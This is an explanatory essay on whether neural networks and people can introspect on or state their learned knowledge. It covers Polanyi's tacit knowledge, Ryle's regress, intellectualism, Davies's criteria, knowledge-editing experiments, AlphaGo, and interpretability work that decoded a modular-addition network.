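# Can neural networks introspect on what they have learned, or state it in words?

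## The claim, the two cases and the terms needed to test it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides what someone does but that they do not or cannot state. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, named the idea and, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In his examples, we pick out a familiar face among thousands of strangers and keep a bicycle upright, but we usually cannot say how. A brain learns such things by changing the connections between its neurons. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind image recognisers and chatbots, also learns by changing connections. This similarity has prompted the more general claim that no neural network, biological or artificial, can read off or state the knowledge that its training stored in it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put forward one version of this claim.

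### Polanyi's two cases

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi wrote that he could ride a bicycle and pick out his raincoat "among twenty others", but could not say clearly how he did either (quoted in Thornton 2020, *Tacit knowledge second stab*). In *The Tacit Dimension*, he used a face instead of the raincoat. We can recognise a person's face among a million, he wrote, but we usually cannot tell how, and he concluded that most of this knowledge cannot be put into words.

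Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, treats riding a bicycle and recognising something as the same phenomenon. He describes a cyclist who may have "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how he keeps his balance but rides on regardless. Because the cyclist's muscles still do the right things in the right order, Polanyi credits him with knowing the elementary acts as well as the whole performance, and says only that he cannot tell what the acts are.

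Polanyi's explanation rests on two kinds of awareness. We have focal awareness of whatever we attend to, such as the road ahead or a friend across the street. We have subsidiary awareness of the things we rely on while attending to it, such as small shifts of weight or the set of a mouth. Tacit knowing is his name for the act that joins many such clues into the one thing we attend to. We can join the clues this way only while our attention is on something else. Polanyi (1966) writes in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that a pianist can paralyse himself by concentrating on his fingers. Someone asked to describe the clues is likewise being asked to attend to them directly.

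Polanyi had further evidence about faces. He observed that any description we give of an acquaintance usually fits millions of other people. The British police of his day assembled likenesses from slides of 550 facial features, but the result was still only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking about. Polanyi also relied on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when questioned.

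### How a network stores what it learns

According to *How do neurons know?*, an essay on the neuroscience of knowledge, what a person knows depends on the particular way their neurons are connected. Experience strengthens some of these connections, called synapses, and weakens others. In an artificial network, the connection strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them using feedback on the network's answers.

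Neither kind of network stores each item of knowledge in its own place. In the 1920s Karl Lashley trained twenty rats on a maze, removed a different area of cortex from each and tested them again. If the route were stored in one spot, one rat should have forgotten it. Instead, every rat was somewhat impaired but still somewhat competent, and the rats that had lost more tissue did worse. Later work with better methods upheld the conclusion that brains spread information across neurons. *How do neurons know?* adds that many details of how real neurons do this are unsettled, and that much of the general understanding comes from computer models.

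A very small model is enough to show the principle. Take a recogniser whose one job is to tell Anna from other people, and which has two measurements to go on: how far apart the eyes are and how long the nose is, each on a scale from 0 to 5. It has three weights. One multiplies the eye score, one multiplies the nose score, and the last, known as the bias, goes into the total as it stands:

total = (eye weight × eye score) + (nose weight × nose score) + bias

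A total above zero means yes, and any other total means no. All three weights start at zero. After a wrong "no", the training rule adds the face's two scores to the matching weights and 1 to the bias. After a wrong "yes", it subtracts the same amounts. After a right answer, it changes nothing. The right answer is yes for Anna, who scores 2 for eyes and 1 for nose, and no for Ben, who scores 1 and 4.

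| Face shown | Total | Answer | Weights afterwards (eyes, nose, bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | no (wrong) | 2, 1, 1 |
| Ben | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | yes (wrong) | 1, −3, 0 |
| Anna | 2 − 3 + 0 = −1 | no (wrong) | 3, −2, 1 |
| Ben | 3 − 8 + 1 = −4 | no (right) | 3, −2, 1 |
| Anna | 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 | yes (right) | 3, −2, 1 |

After three corrections the recogniser gets both faces right, and everything it has learned is stored in the weights 3, −2 and 1. The eye weight of 3 comes from adding Anna's eye score of 2 twice and subtracting Ben's score of 1 once (2 − 1 + 2), so it records neither person's score. Its effect also depends on the other weights. If the nose weight were −8, Anna's total would drop to −1 and the recogniser would reject her. If all three weights were multiplied by ten, every answer would stay the same.

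No single weight, then, holds a fact about Anna that could be put into a sentence. The 3 means only that wide-set eyes raise the total, which is equally true of recognisers for many other people. But one English sentence can state all three weights together and leave nothing out: "Answer yes when three times the eye score, minus twice the nose score, plus one, is above zero." Whether a comparable sentence exists for a network with many layers and billions of weights is a much harder question, which the toy example doesn't settle.

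The 5 that Anna's face produced is an activation, one of the numbers a network computes while it handles a particular input. Activations change with the next face, while the weights stay as training left them. The nearest equivalents in a brain are the momentary firing of neurons and the lasting strengths of synapses. The distinction matters for self-knowledge because the toy's weights act on its inputs but are never among them, and can be seen only through their effect on how the toy processes a face.

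The artificial networks that can produce sentences about themselves are language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. A running list of activations, called the residual stream, passes up through the stack, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Developers often train a finished model further on a narrower task, which changes its weights again. This is called fine-tuning, and experimenters can use it to put a known piece of learning into a model and then ask the model about it.

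### When a report counts as introspection

A self-report is anything a person or a model says about its own knowledge or processing, whether true or false. Introspection also requires that the report come from the process it describes. If the recogniser had a printer that gave a reason after each yes, it might print "I knew her by her smile". The recogniser does not measure smiles, so the message cannot come from the process it is supposed to describe. A sincere-sounding self-report with some other origin, like this one, is a confabulation.

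Suppose the printer always prints "The eyes decided it". This is correct for Anna, since her eyes added 6 to her total and her nose subtracted 2. If the weights change to −1, 4 and 1, Anna still gets a yes (−2 + 4 + 1 = 3), but now because of her nose, and the printer still prints the same message. The earlier message was therefore a confabulation that happened to be true. A printer wired to compare the two contributions and name the larger would have switched from eyes to nose when the weights changed. Its message would count as introspection, which here means an accurate self-report caused by the state or process it describes. This definition does not require consciousness.

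Accuracy alone is weak evidence of introspection, because people and language models have both absorbed a lot of general talk about how minds and machines work, and a plausible guess will often be right. Establishing introspection requires showing that the report depends on what it describes.

An engineer can open the recogniser and read off the three weights without using the printer. This is outside decoding, which means finding out what a network has learned by measuring or altering its internals, without asking it. Much outside decoding of large networks relies on two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information, such as whose face is in the picture, from a network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations or weights, made to see what depends on them. For example, setting the toy's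 nose weight to zero raises Ben's total from −4 to 4, so the recogniser accepts him as Anna, which shows that it had rejected him because of the nose weight.

### Four questions inside "cannot tell"

With these terms the general claim splits into four questions:

- Access: can the system get at its own knowledge in any way other than by using it?
- Expressibility: do any words state the knowledge, whoever finds them?
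- Decoding: can an outsider with instruments find out what the system knows?
- Usefulness: could a hearer who had the words do anything with them?

The answers for the recogniser without its printer are mixed. It has no access, because its weights can affect only a yes-or-no output. Its knowledge is expressible, since the sentence above states it, and an engineer can decode it in seconds. That sentence would help someone with a ruler and a photograph, but it would be nearly useless for finding Anna at a crowded party.

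Polanyi's own answers about the cyclist are also mixed. The cyclist has poor access, since he may be quite wrong about what he does. On decoding, Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and that research might find out how we stay upright. On expressibility, he printed a rule for steering out of a fall, though Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, denies that riders follow it. But he denied that such a rule is useful on its own, calling it "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

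With faces, the doubt is more about whether what we have learned can be put into words. University classes train students to identify diseases, rocks and plants by their characteristic look, and Polanyi held that neither words nor pictures can convey what the students learn. Whether such knowledge can be stated depends partly on what we count as words. Thornton points out that someone can say "because of how it looks here" while indicating the fall of a sleeve. He concludes that we can articulate tacit knowledge only through practical demonstration, to people able to follow it, and never in words alone. Even if we could decode this knowledge from the brain, the result might not help anyone recognise a face. A complete record of the neurons that fire at the sight of a friend would be a long table of numbers, and someone would still have to turn it into sentences. A machine with callipers might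 be able to use those sentences to identify the friend, while a person looking for the friend at a station could not.

Polanyi did not keep these questions separate. His 1962 article opens with access, using the example of a rider who cannot say what his muscles do. A page later, he considers the objection that we do teach skills. He replies that teaching leaves a gap that the pupil must bridge by his own effort, and that a pupil who bridges it has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. "This is the sense", he adds, in which we know things we cannot tell. That point is about usefulness to a hearer, and it could hold even for a rider with perfect insight into his own balance.

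### Three strengths of the claim

The claim also has three versions of increasing strength. The weakest is that nobody has stated the knowledge so far. A stronger version is that the system that holds the knowledge cannot state it, even if others can. The strongest is that nobody can ever state it, with any instruments.

All of these versions appear in Polanyi's work. He defends only the mildest when he says that motion studies do not contradict him, because people could ride before anyone had made the studies. He comes near the version about the holder when he describes an experiment by Hefferline and colleagues, in which a person learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times. Polanyi called knowledge at this level "unspecifiable in a stronger sense",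 although the experimenters could specify what the subject could not. His remark that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable" reflects the strongest version. He based it on the idea that every explicit statement needs someone to understand and apply it.

The sociologist Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge along similar lines. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, belongs to the body, and scientists might in principle spell it out even if riders cannot. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and we cannot yet picture how to make it explicit.

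*How do neurons know?* lists, among the things its author knows, how to change a tyre, which the author can put into words, and how to construct a logical argument, which the author cannot. Both depend on connections between neurons, so being stored in connection strengths does not by itself stop knowledge from being put into words. However strong the claim is, it must therefore be limited either to know-how, meaning knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is so, or to the connection strengths themselves, rather than what they enable a person to say.

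Different evidence bears on each version. A single correct statement of how riders balance, from a physicist or anyone else, would refute the mildest claim for bicycles, but it would not show whether riders could have produced the statement themselves. To test the version about the holder, researchers have to question the holder and check the replies against independent evidence of what the holder knows. For people, this evidence comes from controlled experiments and brain recordings. For language models, it can come from fine-tuning that planted the knowledge, or from probes and interventions. Silence or wrong answers are only weak evidence for this version, because a better question might have drawn a better answer. Formal arguments about whether a system can contain a description of itself also bear on this version.

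Failed attempts cannot prove the strongest version of the claim, because a later attempt might succeed. Proving it requires a philosophical or mathematical argument that success is impossible. A single piece of know-how that was decoded and put fully into words would be a counterexample. Usefulness needs a different test, in which people who lack the skill are given the words and measured to see whether they improve.

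## Philosophical arguments over whether skill can be stated

More than seventy years ago, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that no amount of factual knowledge constitutes know-how. Of all the philosophical arguments, his comes closest to proving that nobody can put skill into words.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked what he called the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, an action is intelligent only if the person first thinks of a suitable rule and then carries it out, as if a chef had to recite each recipe to himself before cooking. Ryle's argument against it goes like this:

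1. Suppose an action is intelligent only if an earlier act of thinking about how to do it guided it.
2. Thinking about how to do something is itself an act, which people do well or badly.
3. Stupid thinking cannot make the action that follows it intelligent, so the earlier act must be intelligent too.

The supposition implies that the earlier act needs a still earlier one to guide it, and so on without end, so no intelligent action could start. Since people do act intelligently, Ryle concludes that the supposition is false.

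He says the trouble begins in two places, choosing a maxim and applying it. A man about to rescue someone from drowning has to think of a maxim that fits the emergency, rather than a cooking recipe or a rule of logic. If choosing that maxim took a further rule about relevance, he would need another rule to choose that one. Once he has the right maxim, he still has to apply a general statement to a particular situation, so a soldier who accepts everything the strategist Clausewitz wrote may still be a poor general.

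Ryle's 1945 address *Knowing How and Knowing That* uses an example about reasoning, which he took from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows from them. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as another premise but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Adding more statements of this kind won't help, because he lacks the ability to infer one statement from others.

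The weak point is the supposition that people must consider a fact before they can act on it. Someone who knows that a door opens towards her pulls the handle without first reciting the fact. If knowledge of a fact can guide action in this way, no regress starts, and know-how might still consist of knowing facts that one uses without reciting them. Philosophers disagree about how much of this Ryle meant to rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* lists several competing reconstructions of the argument, while the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that framing the dispute in terms of hidden mental states already assumes that Ryle was wrong.

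Ryle argues against the idea that skill consists of knowing facts without stating them. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. Ryle argues that calling the clever player's knowledge "implicit" does not help, because a fool could know the same facts, implicitly or otherwise, and not know how to use them.

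None of this shows that skill cannot be described. Ryle thought it "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. Aristotle extracted rules from people who already reasoned well, as Izaak Walton did from anglers and Mrs Beeton from cooks. Yet Ryle also remarks in the address that experts in fields such as mathematics and tactics "can only show what they know". The two claims are compatible if the remark is about passing on a skill, since a complete statement of a method may exist without giving the skill to anyone who accepts it. On this reading, the regress concerns whether words are useful to a hearer, not whether the skill can be stated. Ryle still thought rules had some use, and called them "banisters for toddlers" because they help people who are still learning.

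The recogniser that tells Anna from Ben is a small example of the same point. One sentence states all its weights, but someone still has to do the sum before the sentence can be used to recognise anybody. Something has to apply knowledge without consulting a further statement of it, and in the recogniser the weights do this. This is why even a complete statement of the weights cannot replace them.

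Ryle offers examples but no proof on whether skilled people have access to what they know. His best example is a witty man who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but has no recipe to give us. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) compares him with the specialists whom AI researchers interviewed in the 1970s to build programs from experts' rules. Very often the specialists could not say what rules they used, if they used any. This is stronger evidence that skilled people have not stated their knowledge than that they cannot. Ryle himself notes that a capable person might explain badly because giving advice also takes the abilities to abstract, to express and to impress, which many capable people lack.

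*Deep Learning and Knowledge* argues that deep neural networks have know-how but do not, in general, produce "knowledge with a rationale", meaning knowledge backed by a theory of why it holds. It uses an example from Leibniz. The ancient peoples of Europe had always seen day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, and without astronomy they could not tell that the pattern would fail in the far north. But they could state the pattern in a single sentence. Similarly, a network could have no rationale for what it does and still have learned something that is easy to state.

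### Know-how as knowledge of a fact

For decades most philosophers took Ryle's distinction for granted. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson with reopening the debate in 2001, in an article called "Knowing How". They argued that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts after all. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* sets out their analysis using a cyclist called Hannah. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way of riding, call it *w*, that meets two conditions:

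- Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle.
- She grasps this fact under a "practical mode of presentation".

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something, and one fact can have several. Suppose a shopper sees a woman with an open handbag on a security monitor. She thinks "that woman's bag is open" and does nothing. Then she realises that she is the woman on the screen, and reaches for her bag. The fact is the same throughout, but only the first-person way of thinking about it makes her act. Stanley and Williamson hold that Hannah's way of thinking about *w* is likewise tied to action. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, objects that their whole case depends on this likeness to first-person thought. Stanley and Williamson had themselves admitted that a proper account of practical modes of presentation was "quite a substantial philosophical task".

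Stanley (2011) developed the view at book length in *Know How*. He says that learning to swim is learning a fact that answers the question "How could you swim?" He defines a fact as a true proposition, and a proposition as the sort of thing we can believe or assert. This suggests that what a swimmer knows could be put into words, but he adds that we cannot always learn a fact from a book, because some ways of thinking about things "cannot be acquired by mere description".

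Hannah could say, while riding, "This is a way for me to ride a bicycle." Her sentence is true, and if Stanley is right it may even express what she knows. Like Thornton's remark about the sleeve, though, it needs something to point at. Someone who only read the sentence would learn almost nothing from it, since it leaves out when to steer and how far. Intellectualism, Stanley's side of the debate, therefore removes one supposed obstacle to stating know-how, the idea that it is the wrong kind of thing for anyone to assert. It does not describe *w* or guarantee that Hannah could.

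Stanley's theory changes little about how useful stated knowledge is, apart from the vocabulary. Both he and Ryle would expect someone who has only read cycling manuals to be unable to ride. Ryle would say that she lacks know-how, and Stanley would say that she lacks the practical way of thinking about the fact.

Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, raises a related objection, which he calls the sufficiency problem. It seems that someone could know any given fact about an activity without knowing how to do it. A non-swimmer could know, of some particular way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. Glick argues that practical modes of presentation do not solve this problem for the intellectualist. They may fail however we define a practical grasp. If grasping a way of swimming practically means being able to swim that way, then the theory explains know-how by the very skill it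 was supposed to explain, and Ryle could accept it. If it means something less, a non-swimmer could presumably have it too.

Intellectualists can reply that knowing how to do something doesn't require being able to do it. A ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she cannot perform, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that many philosophers have confused know-how with ability. If the instructor does have know-how, her case supports the view that it can be stated, because she teaches largely in words. Ryle described similar people, who know the generalisations about cooking or driving well enough to teach them but perform badly themselves. He took them as evidence that the generalisations are not the skill. On either view, these teachers can state much of how to do the thing, and neither side has an argument that the rest cannot be stated.

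### Which rules are inside a network

Before we ask whether a network could state a rule, we need a way to tell whether it contains the rule. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed one in 1990, and Budding (2025) applies it to today's systems in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

Davies was looking for something between a program that stores a rule in readable form and looks it up when needed, and a system whose behaviour merely fits the rule. The same behaviour can fit more than one rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat". W. V. Quine had raised this difficulty against Noam Chomsky's idea that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. If speakers can't tell us the rules, and many sets of rules fit what they say, it is unclear what makes one set the one that guides them.

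Davies's answer is that a network has tacit knowledge of a rule when its internal causes are organised in the way the rule describes. He sets three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The network's inputs and outputs stand for something. The words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" clearly do.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that belong together in meaning lead to their outputs through one shared mechanism. Every prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower, however worded, goes through the same part of the process, and prompts about the Brandenburg Gate go through another.
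- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that belong together in meaning also have some physical feature in common inside the network, such as a pattern of activation, and this feature is what brings in the right mechanism. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

Davies's account depends mainly on causal systematicity, and the toy recogniser shows how to test for it. The recogniser uses its nose weight in every answer. If the engineer sets that weight to zero, the total can never fall below 1, so the recogniser lets in every face and not just Ben's. A program that only stores the list "Anna yes, Ben no" gives the same answers for Anna and Ben, but changing Ben's entry doesn't change anyone else's answer. An intervention can therefore distinguish the two systems even though they behave identically on those two faces. Davies's account deals with Quine's question in the same way.

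Davies denied that the neural networks of his day could meet the conditions. They represented each item as a pattern across many units, and the pattern changed with context, so "coffee" had a slightly different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". He reasoned that without a feature common to all the coffee inputs, nothing could reliably activate a common mechanism.

Budding replies that he asked for too much. Language models begin by turning each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. She thinks this similarity is enough, and that the feature need not be identical each time, provided the network can pick out inputs of the same kind and treat them alike. This is plausible, but similar embeddings do not prove that the inputs share a mechanism later in the network, and evidence for that has to come from interventions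 on the network.

Her main evidence is an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted a language model's activations until it stopped answering a factual prompt correctly, then restored the activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They then rewrote weights in one of these modules to link the Eiffel Tower with Rome. After a successful edit, the model's answers also changed for reworded prompts and mostly stayed the same for unrelated ones. When an edit moved the tower to Berlin instead, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk there. That would be surprising if the model had only memorised separate sentences about the tower.

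Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to reworded prompts or changed unrelated facts, and the model, GPT-J, is an early one. More seriously, Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work and found that edits in other places succeeded about as well. Davies's condition requires a common cause, and if edits in any of several places can produce the desired answer, a successful edit is poor evidence that the experimenters have found that cause.

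Even if Budding is right, it does not follow that language models are unable to say what they know, because Davies uses "tacit" in a sense of his own. A model that meets his conditions for the location of the Eiffel Tower can also print "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", though it may be unable to report the mechanism behind that answer. Passing Davies's test shows that the network contains something definite that a self-report could describe correctly or incorrectly, but does not show that such a report is impossible.

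Budding raises the strongest version of the claim, but only as a possibility. She distinguishes knowledge that is tacit because finding it takes a lot of interpretive work from knowledge that is tacit because its meaning can't be described even in principle. She doesn't argue that any network has the second kind. She also observes that what we can describe depends on the concepts we have, and that a technical vocabulary may capture a structure that everyday words miss. What the holder of the knowledge can state also depends on the concepts they have. A child who says "the dogs bark" and "the dog barks" follows a rule about subjects and verbs without having the concept of either. A linguist can state the rule, and the child may be able to state it too after a few grammar lessons.

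### What AlphaGo could show of its reasoning

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, suggests a cleaner division between what a system can explain and what it can't. Its tree search works through sequences of possible moves and likely replies, and its neural network estimates how promising the resulting positions are. AlphaGo could justify a move by displaying the lines of play it had searched, since each is a series of board positions. But the network's estimates come from the combined effect of an enormous number of games, and it is extremely hard to explain how any one estimate depends on any of those games.

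Human experts seem to be in a similar position. A strong player can often recite the lines she considered but not say why one position felt better than another. This gap affects every line she recites, because each line has to stop somewhere, and judging whether the final position is good depends on that feeling or, in the machine's case, on the network. Ryle's regress is similar in that a series of explicit steps depends at some point on a competence that is not a further step.

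The division also explains how a system could give convincing reasons that were not its own. Engineers could easily modify AlphaGo to look for lines of play that happen to agree with its network's verdict and display them. A human player might find these lines persuasive, but they would be confabulation, because the verdict would have been the same without them. People can confabulate too, and there is a rough test for it. Suppose a man advises against teaching a friend some productivity system and cites a study. If he learns that the study is worthless and remains just as opposed to the idea, the study was never what convinced him.

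Demanding reasons can also make performance worse. A Go master who allowed himself only the moves he could justify to a beginner would play less well, and so would AlphaGo if its designers shifted effort from the network to the search. In such cases it is better to ask for the judgement's track record. The man with the friend might say that he has watched about a hundred people try to change their habits, and that hunches like this one have been right more often than not. A self-report like this doesn't put his knowledge into words, but it can still be useful because it tells the listener how far to rely on the hunch.

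The AlphaGo argument is convincing about AlphaGo itself, which produces moves and scores and cannot describe its network in words. It is much less convincing about whether anyone else could describe that network. Tracing a judgement back to the games that shaped it is a different task from saying what the judgement responds to. The toy recogniser is easy to describe even though its weights preserve neither face's scores. A much larger network may not be easy to describe, but the difficulty of tracing its training does not show this. Researchers have since drawn teachable chess concepts out of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. In any case, "extremely hard to explain" describes only the current state of the art.

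### Unsaid or unsayable

Sceptics about tacit knowledge suspect that the label mostly reflects a lack of effort. Adjusting a recipe to feed more people can look like a mysterious knack to someone who has never learned proportions. Calling knowledge tacit is also convenient for experts, because it excuses them from examining it and protects it from criticism. Even riding a bicycle can be partly explained. A learner who is told that a bicycle is much easier to balance while it keeps moving may avoid mistakes she would otherwise discover by falling off. The sceptics argue that if words can replace some of the practice, that part of the skill could always have been put into words.

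The inference is sound as far as it goes. It refutes the claim that a whole skill can't be put into words just because the person who has it can't describe it. It also supports the sensible rule of trying hard to explain something before deciding that nobody can. But it doesn't show how much would remain unexplained after everyone had tried. The sceptics' example leaves out steering, and most of the support for their view comes from personal experience of teaching and being taught.

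An obvious objection is that if words could carry the whole skill, a novice who had read them should be able to ride a bicycle well at the first attempt. No known instructions make this possible. Snowboarders report something similar. Being told to keep your weight on the front foot and turn your body before the board helps, but the advice seems to help much more alongside a demonstration.

The result of this novice test depends partly on whether the words are complete, but also on whether the novice can carry out what she understands. A rider has to notice that she is tipping over and correct it within moments, while sentences take time to recall and follow, so she might understand every movement perfectly and still be too slow. Collins similarly suggests that people could cycle by following written rules if everything happened slowly enough. If he is right, an ordinary novice fails because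 she reacts too slowly, and better sentences would not fix that.

The test is therefore more informative when the novice succeeds than when she fails. If she rides well straight after reading a page of instructions, someone has put a way of riding into words that a reader can use. If she falls off, the instructions may have left something out, or her body may have been unable to follow them in time. One way to find out which is to give the same instructions to a machine with fast enough sensors and motors. If the machine stays upright, the instructions were sufficient for riding.

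A control program that balances a bicycle might still fail to state what a human rider knows, because people may balance it another way. Similarly, a network that sorts cats from dogs may rely on the pupils when we had assumed it relied on the ears. Quine's question therefore applies to bicycles as well. To put a rider's knowledge into words, we need evidence about which rule actually guides the rider.

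## Formal arguments from size, self-description and computing cost

Philosophical arguments about skill do not settle whether anyone could state everything a trained network has learned. Geoffrey Hinton doubts it because the knowledge is spread over a huge number of weights, and no simple rule seems to summarise them.

In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), an interview, Hinton gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. He says that anyone who wants to know how it works needs to see its weights, or a very large set of images with the network's answers. The images and answers would be enough because one could train a second network on them. He thinks people are in the same position. Most of them believe they can explain how they recognise a 2, but Hinton can then find a 2 that breaks their rule, such as one with a vertical tail. In a 2018 interview with Wired, he argued that if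 there were a simple rule for spotting a pedestrian in a picture, someone would have found it long ago.

### Millions of weights

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) begins by contrasting a network's code with its weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and its designers can inspect all of them but may still be unable to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

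Lillicrap and Kording explain the contrast by how far each kind of knowledge can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go, where any short list leaves out many others that would still improve play. They expect most human knowledge to resemble knowledge of Go, because the world is full of particular facts that no general principle implies, such as that clowns often hold balloons.

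AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012, has about 60 million weights, or 480 million bits at 8 bits each. At 39 bits a second, a common estimate for ordinary speech, reciting them all would take about 12.3 million seconds, or 142 days without a break. Even this is optimistic, because it requires reading out almost five weights a second. Compression helps, but networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, do not readily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Reciting those would take a little under six hours, and the listener would still not learn how to tell cats from dogs.

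These calculations concern how useful a description is to a listener. A list of weights is a complete statement of what the network computes, and one computer can send it to another in moments. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that a shorter statement would be inaccurate. Suppose a network bases a decision on a hundred features. An explanation covering all of them is too long to be much use, while one covering only the top two omits 98 others that also contributed.

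This dilemma assumes that no description is both short and accurate, but that doesn't follow from the number of weights. A network with a million weights that all equal 1 can be described in one sentence. The number of weights limits how long the shortest description can be, but that description may be far shorter than the limit.

### A short description of 227,000 weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a short description of a network that had looked opaque. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 20 make 7. The network has about 227,000 weights, which would take thirteen hours to recite.

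When they examined the weights and activations, they noticed that almost everything in the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Only five wave frequencies mattered. From these they worked out the method:

1. The network places each input number on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* gets the angle 2π*ka*/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
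2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two numbers to get those of the summed angle. The identity for this is cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, with a similar one for sines.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up these cosines for the five frequencies, which are *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and picks the answer with the highest total.

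Using several frequencies makes the right answer stand out. With *k* = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.71. With all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2. The whole method can be described in one sentence: it turns both numbers into angles at five different frequencies, adds the angles, and chooses the answer where all five waves peak together.

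Nanda and colleagues tested this description with interventions. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with that sum lowered the network's loss, a measure of its error. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else from the output cut it by 70%. The dilemma about short explanations does not apply to this network, because the network works better without the frequencies that the one-sentence description leaves out.

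The weight count also stayed the same throughout training, although what the network had learned changed. At first the network memorised the roughly 3,800 sums in its training set and did badly on the rest. A description of what it had learned would then have had to identify the training sums. After the network developed the general method and lost the memorised answers, a much shorter description was possible.

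Researchers can also miss a short description by using the wrong tool. Networks trained on multiplication in the same kind of clock arithmetic had seemed to use a messier method involving every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent mess to a form of wave analysis that suits addition but not multiplication. It finds that with the right form, only a few frequencies stand out, and that the network multiplies by adding logarithms, as a slide rule does. This weakens Hinton's inference about pedestrians. Decades of failed searching are some evidence against a very simple rule, but little evidence against a rule that is several pages long or in unfamiliar terms.

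Clock arithmetic is a favourable case, though. The task has a short description, so it is not very surprising that a network found a short method for it. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work on one small network. Nobody has described an image recogniser this way, and if the argument about balloons is right, a full description would probably be long even in the best vocabulary. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers may want to look for a proof that a short description is impossible, but they do not claim to have one, and they allow that people may eventually understand these networks.

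### Simple learners that become complicated

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) argues that a learning program can start out short and transparent but will tend to become opaque as it learns. Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation". It draws partly on experience with deep learning, where fairly simple training algorithms produce very complicated networks, and partly on three mathematical results.

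Shane Legg proved that if a program can learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity, the program must be about that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces it. The theorem supports the view that a system with wide knowledge needs a long description, but something long can still be stated. For example, a telephone directory has no short summary, but anyone can read out an entry.

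Wyeth also points out that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, deep knowledge should look like noise from outside. But a compressed file that looks like noise can contain ordinary text that the right program recovers. Trained networks are also far from maximally compressed, since engineers can shrink them considerably.

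The last result, Blum's speedup theorem, shows that some problems have no fastest program, since for any program that solves them there is a much faster one. Wyeth takes this to suggest that better and better algorithms may keep getting more complicated. A commenter on the essay replies that in the standard proof, the faster programs get their speed from tables of answers that nobody could have computed in general. Probably nothing similar happens when a network learns to recognise faces.

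Another commenter makes the most convincing case for Wyeth's conclusion without needing a theorem. A capable system has to know that tyres are usually black, along with countless similar facts. The code would be enormous if programmers wrote all of these into it. If they write a short learning program instead, the facts end up in whatever it learns. This explains why a short training program produces a large body of knowledge. It does not show that the facts can't be put into words, since "tyres are usually black" is a short sentence.

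### Weights that are never an input

A transformer, like the toy recogniser, applies its weights to every input but never receives the weights themselves as input. This might leave a network unable to report its weights, regardless of how many it has.

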